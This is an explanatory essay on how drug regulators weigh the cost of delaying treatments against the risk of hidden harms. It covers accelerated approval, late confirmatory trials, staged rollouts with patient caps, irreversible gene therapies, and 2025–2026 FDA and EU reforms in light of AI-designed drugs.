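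In a large Italian trial called GISSI, published in 1986, 10.7% of patients who received streptokinase died within three weeks, compared with 13.0% of those who did not. At that rate, the delay led to about 2,300 more deaths for every 100,000 patients who could have had the drug but went without it. Lau and colleagues had the advantage of hindsight, since the early trials had seemed to disagree and nobody had combined them in this way in 1973. But the delay was not caused by any biological process, and an AI system that pooled trials as they finished could have found the answer more than a decade earlier.

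Waiting can also prevent a disaster. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. Doctors elsewhere prescribed it to pregnant women, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, very few of them in the United States.

A simple calculation puts both kinds of loss on the same scale. Suppose that *N* patients a year could take a drug and that waiting for more evidence takes *T* years. The drug prevents *b* deaths per patient. There is a probability *q* that it also has a hidden fatal harm, which would kill a share *h* of patients. Then

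deaths from waiting = N × T × b

expected deaths from early release = N × T × q × h

Early release saves more lives on average when b is larger than q × h.

For example, suppose that 50,000 patients a year have a serious disease, and that a new drug prevents 1 death for every 100 of them. There is a 10% chance that the drug causes a fatal cancer in 1 user in 50, and following the trial participants for three more years would show whether it does. Delaying release until then would leave 1,500 people to die whom the drug would have saved. Releasing it now would cause 300 cancer deaths on average, so early release would save a net 1,200 lives. If the disease were milder and the drug prevented only 1 death per 1,000 patients, the delay would lead to 150 deaths, and waiting would be the better choice.

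The average includes the possibility that the drug causes cancer, in which case early release saves 1,500 people and kills 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the trial finishes on time. If early release makes patients unwilling to stay in the trial, and it takes six years instead of three, another 150,000 people take the drug without knowing whether it causes cancer. That adds 150 expected deaths, after allowing for the lives the drug saves.

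Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used a more detailed version of this reasoning to ask how much risk of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept. The usual limit is 2.5%. They estimated that the best limit was 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. A single standard of proof for every disease is therefore too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

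The right decision about releasing a treatment can also differ between countries. In 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine against the diarrhoeal disease rotavirus. Within a year US health officials stopped recommending it because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly 1 infant in 10,000. This was reasonable for the United States, where rotavirus killed very few children. But worldwide, rotavirus killed about 1 child in 300 by the age of five. If the vaccine had prevented only half of those deaths, it would have saved about 17 children for each one with an obstruction. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine everywhere, and the next ones began reaching most countries only in 2006, after trials that each enrolled more than 60,000 infants to rule out the same harm.

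### Approving a drug first and confirming it later

The FDA's main way of releasing drugs on early evidence is accelerated approval, which it created in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease once a surrogate endpoint suggests a benefit, but it normally has to run a confirmatory trial afterwards.

The programme worked especially well for HIV drugs. In 1995 and 1996 the FDA approved the first protease inhibitors, relying heavily on measurements of the virus and of immune cells in patients' blood. Combined with other drugs, they helped cut US deaths from AIDS by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Doctors later found that the inhibitors could cause diabetes and changes in body fat, but a patient who had waited for that information would probably have died first.

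When confirmation is slow, an ineffective drug can stay in use for years, as happened with the pregnancy drug Makena. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 to prevent premature birth, but the confirmatory trial didn't report until 2019, when it found that the drug didn't work. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena the following year, the manufacturer objected, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. Patients used it for 12 years, including four after the trial had reported.

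Many confirmatory trials run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished trials, and 35 of them had at least one trial past its original completion date. One trial was nearly 12 years late. Even finished trials often fail to show that a drug helps patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 through 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown such a benefit for 43% of these uses, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval.

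In December 2022, Congress tried to fix the delays with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval. The FDA explained what it expects in draft guidance from January 2025, including that patients have started to enrol. Starting the trial early should help because recruiting patients is much harder once they can get the drug from their own doctor.

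The reform doesn't cover drugs that reach patients by other routes. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of drug approvals for adult cancers. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. A company with a regular approval has less reason to find out whether its drug lengthens lives, because the approval doesn't depend on the result.

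The FDA can also demand studies after a regular approval. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* distinguishes postmarketing requirements, which a company must finish by a set deadline, from postmarketing commitments, which it agrees to voluntarily. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) followed several hundred such studies from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed about half and had not started about a fifth.

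Learning how often these studies finish on time is difficult because the FDA's public database removes a study a year after the company fulfils the requirement or the agency releases it from the obligation. For *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, researchers had to search archived copies of the database and file a freedom of information request to find missing deadlines. The agency could fix this cheaply by leaving old entries online.

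A required study can find harms that doctors' reports would miss. The FDA approved the arthritis pill tofacitinib in 2012 and required a long safety trial, which compared it with older injected drugs in 4,362 patients over a median of four years. In the trial, 3.4% of patients on tofacitinib had a heart attack or stroke or died from heart disease, compared with 2.5% of patients on the older drugs. Cancer developed in 4.2% and 2.9%, respectively. As with rofecoxib, individual cases would not have stood out. But the boxed warning about these harms did not come until 2021, nearly nine years after approval.

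### Releasing a treatment in stages

A regulator could cap the number of users and raise the cap as evidence arrives, instead of choosing between a small trial and unlimited sales. The table below applies this to an imaginary AI-designed pill that patients take for life. A trial treats 1,000 people in the first year. Another 10,000 people start the drug in year two, and another 100,000 at the beginning of year three. Anyone can have it from year five.

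The third column uses the rule of three, which assumes that nobody has had the harm in question. The fourth uses the earlier formula for common illnesses. It covers the first year of use and compares the people who start at each stage with an equally large group who don't take the drug.

| Decision point | People treated so far | Rare harms that the evidence excludes | Smallest rise it would probably detect in an illness that affects 1% of people a year | What it can't exclude |
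|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 1,000 | Risks above 1 in 330 in the first year | 1.7 percentage points | Rarer harms, and anything after the first year |
| End of year 2 | 11,000 | Risks above 1 in 3,700 in the first year | 0.4 points | Second-year risks below 1 in 330, and anything later |
| End of year 4 | 111,000 | Risks above 1 in 37,000 in the first two years | 0.13 points | Fourth-year risks below 1 in 330, and anything later |
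| End of year 10 | At least 111,000 | Risks above 1 in 37,000 in the first eight years | Depends on how many in the comparison group have stayed off the drug | Tenth-year risks below 1 in 330, anything later, and most harms to patients' children |

By the end of year four, this schedule leaves little uncertainty about rare early harms. Late harms are still almost as uncertain as at the start, because only the 1,000 trial participants have used the drug for four years. A larger first trial would reduce that uncertainty more than a larger third stage would.

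The cap should be tighter when the drug's benefit is smaller. If the drug prevents 1 death for every 100 users in the first year, a trial with no drug-related deaths has already excluded any first-year harm large enough to outweigh the benefit. A cap would then lead to avoidable deaths, and only concern about harm in later years could justify it. If the drug prevents only 1 death for every 3,000 users, the trial can't exclude a fatal harm nine times as large as the benefit. After the second stage, the largest fatal harm that can't be excluded falls to 1 death for every 3,700 users, just below the benefit.

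Evidence from one stage also applies only to people like those who took part. In June 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for children aged four and five who could still walk. A year later it extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. The FDA restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk and added a boxed warning. Older patients weigh more, so they receive a larger total dose than could be tested in small children.

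Regulators have little experience with strict caps on patient numbers. From 2014 to 2016, the European Medicines Agency ran its adaptive pathways pilot, in which a medicine would go first to a narrow group of patients and then to wider ones. Critics doubted that companies would collect good data after the first approval, and the record of delayed confirmatory trials partly supports them.

When a cap limits how many people can get a treatment, a lottery is a fair way to choose them, and it also creates the comparison group assumed in the table. During the 2015 Ebola outbreak in Guinea, researchers identified the contacts of each new patient and randomly assigned each group of contacts to be vaccinated either immediately or three weeks later. Starting ten days after assignment, there were no cases among people vaccinated immediately and 16 in the groups that had to wait. Because the delay was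 so short, the lottery could not show whether the vaccine caused later harms. Almost everyone eligible had been vaccinated by then, leaving too few unvaccinated people for comparison.

A slower rollout can preserve the comparison between treated and untreated people for decades. Starting in 1986, the Gambia introduced hepatitis B vaccination for newborns area by area, in random order, over about four years. About 60,000 children received the vaccine and a similar number did not. Researchers planned to compare liver cancer rates in the two groups about 30 years later. The country could not have vaccinated everyone at once, so randomising the order had little downside.

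A registry records every patient who takes a drug, so investigators know how many people have taken it, which they can't learn from voluntary reports. It can also make treatment safer. The schizophrenia drug clozapine sometimes destroys white blood cells, which can be fatal. When it went on sale in the United States in 1990, pharmacies could dispense it only to patients with recent blood tests. Among the 99,502 patients registered in the first five years, 12 died of this reaction, compared with the 149 deaths expected from earlier experience. But a registry that makes sense for a new drug can become a burden later. The FDA ended the clozapine programme in June 2025, partly because the paperwork was keeping patients from a drug they needed.

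A gene therapy usually needs several of these methods. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* distinguishes four types of evidence that US and European regulators require after approval: longer follow-up, randomised comparisons, registries, and data on additional patient groups.

Staged release also needs rules for when to stop. If investigators test the data once at the usual 5% level, a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing harmful or beneficial by luck. If they test five times as the data accumulate, the chance of a false result rises to 14%, and with ten tests it is 19%. Using AI to check the data every day could raise it further unless investigators correct for the repeated tests.

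Checking trial data repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive, so statisticians demand stronger evidence at each look than they would for a single analysis. For five looks, the commonly used Pocock boundary requires a result that chance would produce only 1.6% of the time, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very strict at first and relaxes almost to the usual standard by the last look. It is better suited to proving a benefit, because it rarely stops a trial on little data. For a serious harm, investigators may prefer a looser rule and accept more false alarms, since pausing a release for a month usually does less harm than continuing with a dangerous drug. They should choose the rule before the first patient starts, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results.

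### Treatments that patients can't stop

A late discovery is less damaging when patients can stop the treatment. Suppose 10,000 people a year start a drug that causes cancer only after ten years of continuous use, and doctors recognise the danger in the eleventh year. By the end of that year, 110,000 people have started it. If the drug is a pill, about 100,000 of them can stop before they reach ten years, but if it permanently changes their genes, all 110,000 remain at risk.

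Treatments that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9 differ in how easily they can be reversed. One drug is injected every two to four weeks, and its effects wear off within weeks of stopping. Another is injected every six months, and its effects take months or a year to wear off. Companies are also testing gene edits that permanently switch off the PCSK9 gene in the liver. People born with a broken PCSK9 gene seem healthy, which suggests that blocking the protein is safe, but doesn't show whether the editing tool also damages other genes.

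Stopping a treatment doesn't always undo its effects. Some women whose mothers took diethylstilbestrol (DES) during pregnancy developed cancer years later. Stopping a drug can help if the harm depends on continued exposure, but for a new drug, nobody may know whether it does.

Cell and gene therapies have already caused late harms that patients couldn't avoid by stopping treatment. The FDA called for a boxed warning about new blood cancers after CAR-T therapy in January 2024, more than six years after it approved the first such therapy. It knew of 22 of these cancers after more than 27,000 treatments, so for most patients the benefit was far larger than the risk. The balance was worse for Skysona, a gene therapy for a fatal brain disease in boys. By 2025, 10 of 67 trial participants had developed blood cancer, and the FDA limited Skysona to patients without a suitable alternative.

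Designers can sometimes build in a way to stop a treatment after it has been given. In 2011, Di Stasi and colleagues reported on immune cells that carried a "suicide gene", which allowed a drug to kill them. When some of these cells attacked patients' own tissues, a single dose of the drug killed more than 90% of the modified cells within 30 minutes. If AI makes it easy to design many versions of a therapy, developers could choose versions that can be stopped this way, even if they work slightly less well.

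Germline edits, which change embryos, eggs or sperm, are the hardest to justify. The person who carries the change can't consent to it and may pass it on to children, so learning its full effects takes generations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Their father had HIV, but standard methods could already prevent him from passing it on, so the edit offered little benefit for an open-ended risk. Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering trials of edited embryos.

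A permanent treatment can still be justified when the alternative is death. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby who had a life-threatening liver enzyme deficiency with a gene edit that a team had developed for him alone in about six months. Waiting ten years for safety data would have made no sense for him.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Treatments like that baby's led the FDA to propose the "plausible mechanism" framework in February 2026. According to the FDA, a developer must identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the therapy targets it, confirm that the therapy hits that target, and know how the disease progresses without treatment. The first trial in people can then serve as the main evidence for approval, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Developers normally need several trials, so this could save years.

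The agency also suggests that developers could later add gene edits for mutations that no trial participant had. The number of AI-designed treatments could grow fastest this way, because each new version might need only a new guide sequence, which directs the editing tool to the right place in the genome.

Doctors can use results from earlier patients to estimate some of the risks of a new version of a treatment, but not all of them. If ten people receive a treatment and none is harmed, the true risk could still be as high as 26%. If ten versions use the same editing protein and delivery particles, and none of the 100 patients who receive them is harmed, doctors can rule out a risk above about 3% from those shared parts. But each guide sequence can cause its own unintended cuts elsewhere in the genome, and doctors can't learn about those from patients who received a different guide.

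The framework mainly concerns diseases so rare that randomised trials aren't feasible. That limits the number of people at risk, but FDA official Tracy Beth Høeg said it could apply to "any diseases, even common" ones that meet the criteria. Larger trials are usually feasible for common diseases, so the argument for relying on a handful of patients is much weaker. Ropes & Gray note that the FDA has recently rejected several rare-disease therapies supported by the kind of evidence the framework describes. The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) is still a draft and describes its recommendations as non-binding.

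Other changes mostly help new drugs arrive sooner. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first trial requires. In October, FDA (2026) began consulting on a new approach to all rare diseases, after introducing a process in 2025 for very small groups of patients with a known genetic defect.

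Frequent changes of leadership make it hard to predict which FDA policies will last. Marty Makary led the agency when it proposed the plausible mechanism framework. In July, RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reported that Makary's acting successor was retreating from some announcements. Another acting commissioner took over in December, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. A confirmatory trial can continue through several commissioners' terms, so a deadline set by law is more dependable than one that an official has promised.

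The European Union is shortening drug approval through a new pharmaceutical law. The law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), and will apply from 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. Osborne Clarke's *EU overhauls pharmaceutical law with sweeping 2026 reform package* (2026) reports that the agreed text cuts the standard scientific assessment from 210 to 180 days and the European Commission's decision from 67 to 46, saving 51 days in total.

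The law also ends the routine renewal of authorisations after five years, except where regulators want a time limit for safety reasons. This removes a scheduled review at about the age when many first safety problems emerge. The effect is probably small, because European regulators can act on a safety signal at any time, but time limits would suit treatments with unknown long-term effects.

Another provision allows "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators adapt the rules under close supervision for products that don't fit them, including personalised medicines and products that incorporate AI. A sandbox would be a good place to test exposure caps and randomised rollout, though Osborne Clarke doesn't mention either.

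The first test of these policies on a drug designed largely by computer may come soon. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA's decision on zasocitinib is due in mid-March 2027. Most patients who would take this pill have a disease that is unpleasant but rarely fatal, and they can stop taking it, so waiting would do only modest harm, as would a mistake that doctors catch early. Zasocitinib blocks an enzyme in the same family as those blocked by tofacitinib, but it is designed to be much more selective. Learning whether that selectivity avoids tofacitinib's heart and cancer risks will require following thousands of patients for years, and a trial that began at approval would be unlikely to produce results before the early 2030s.
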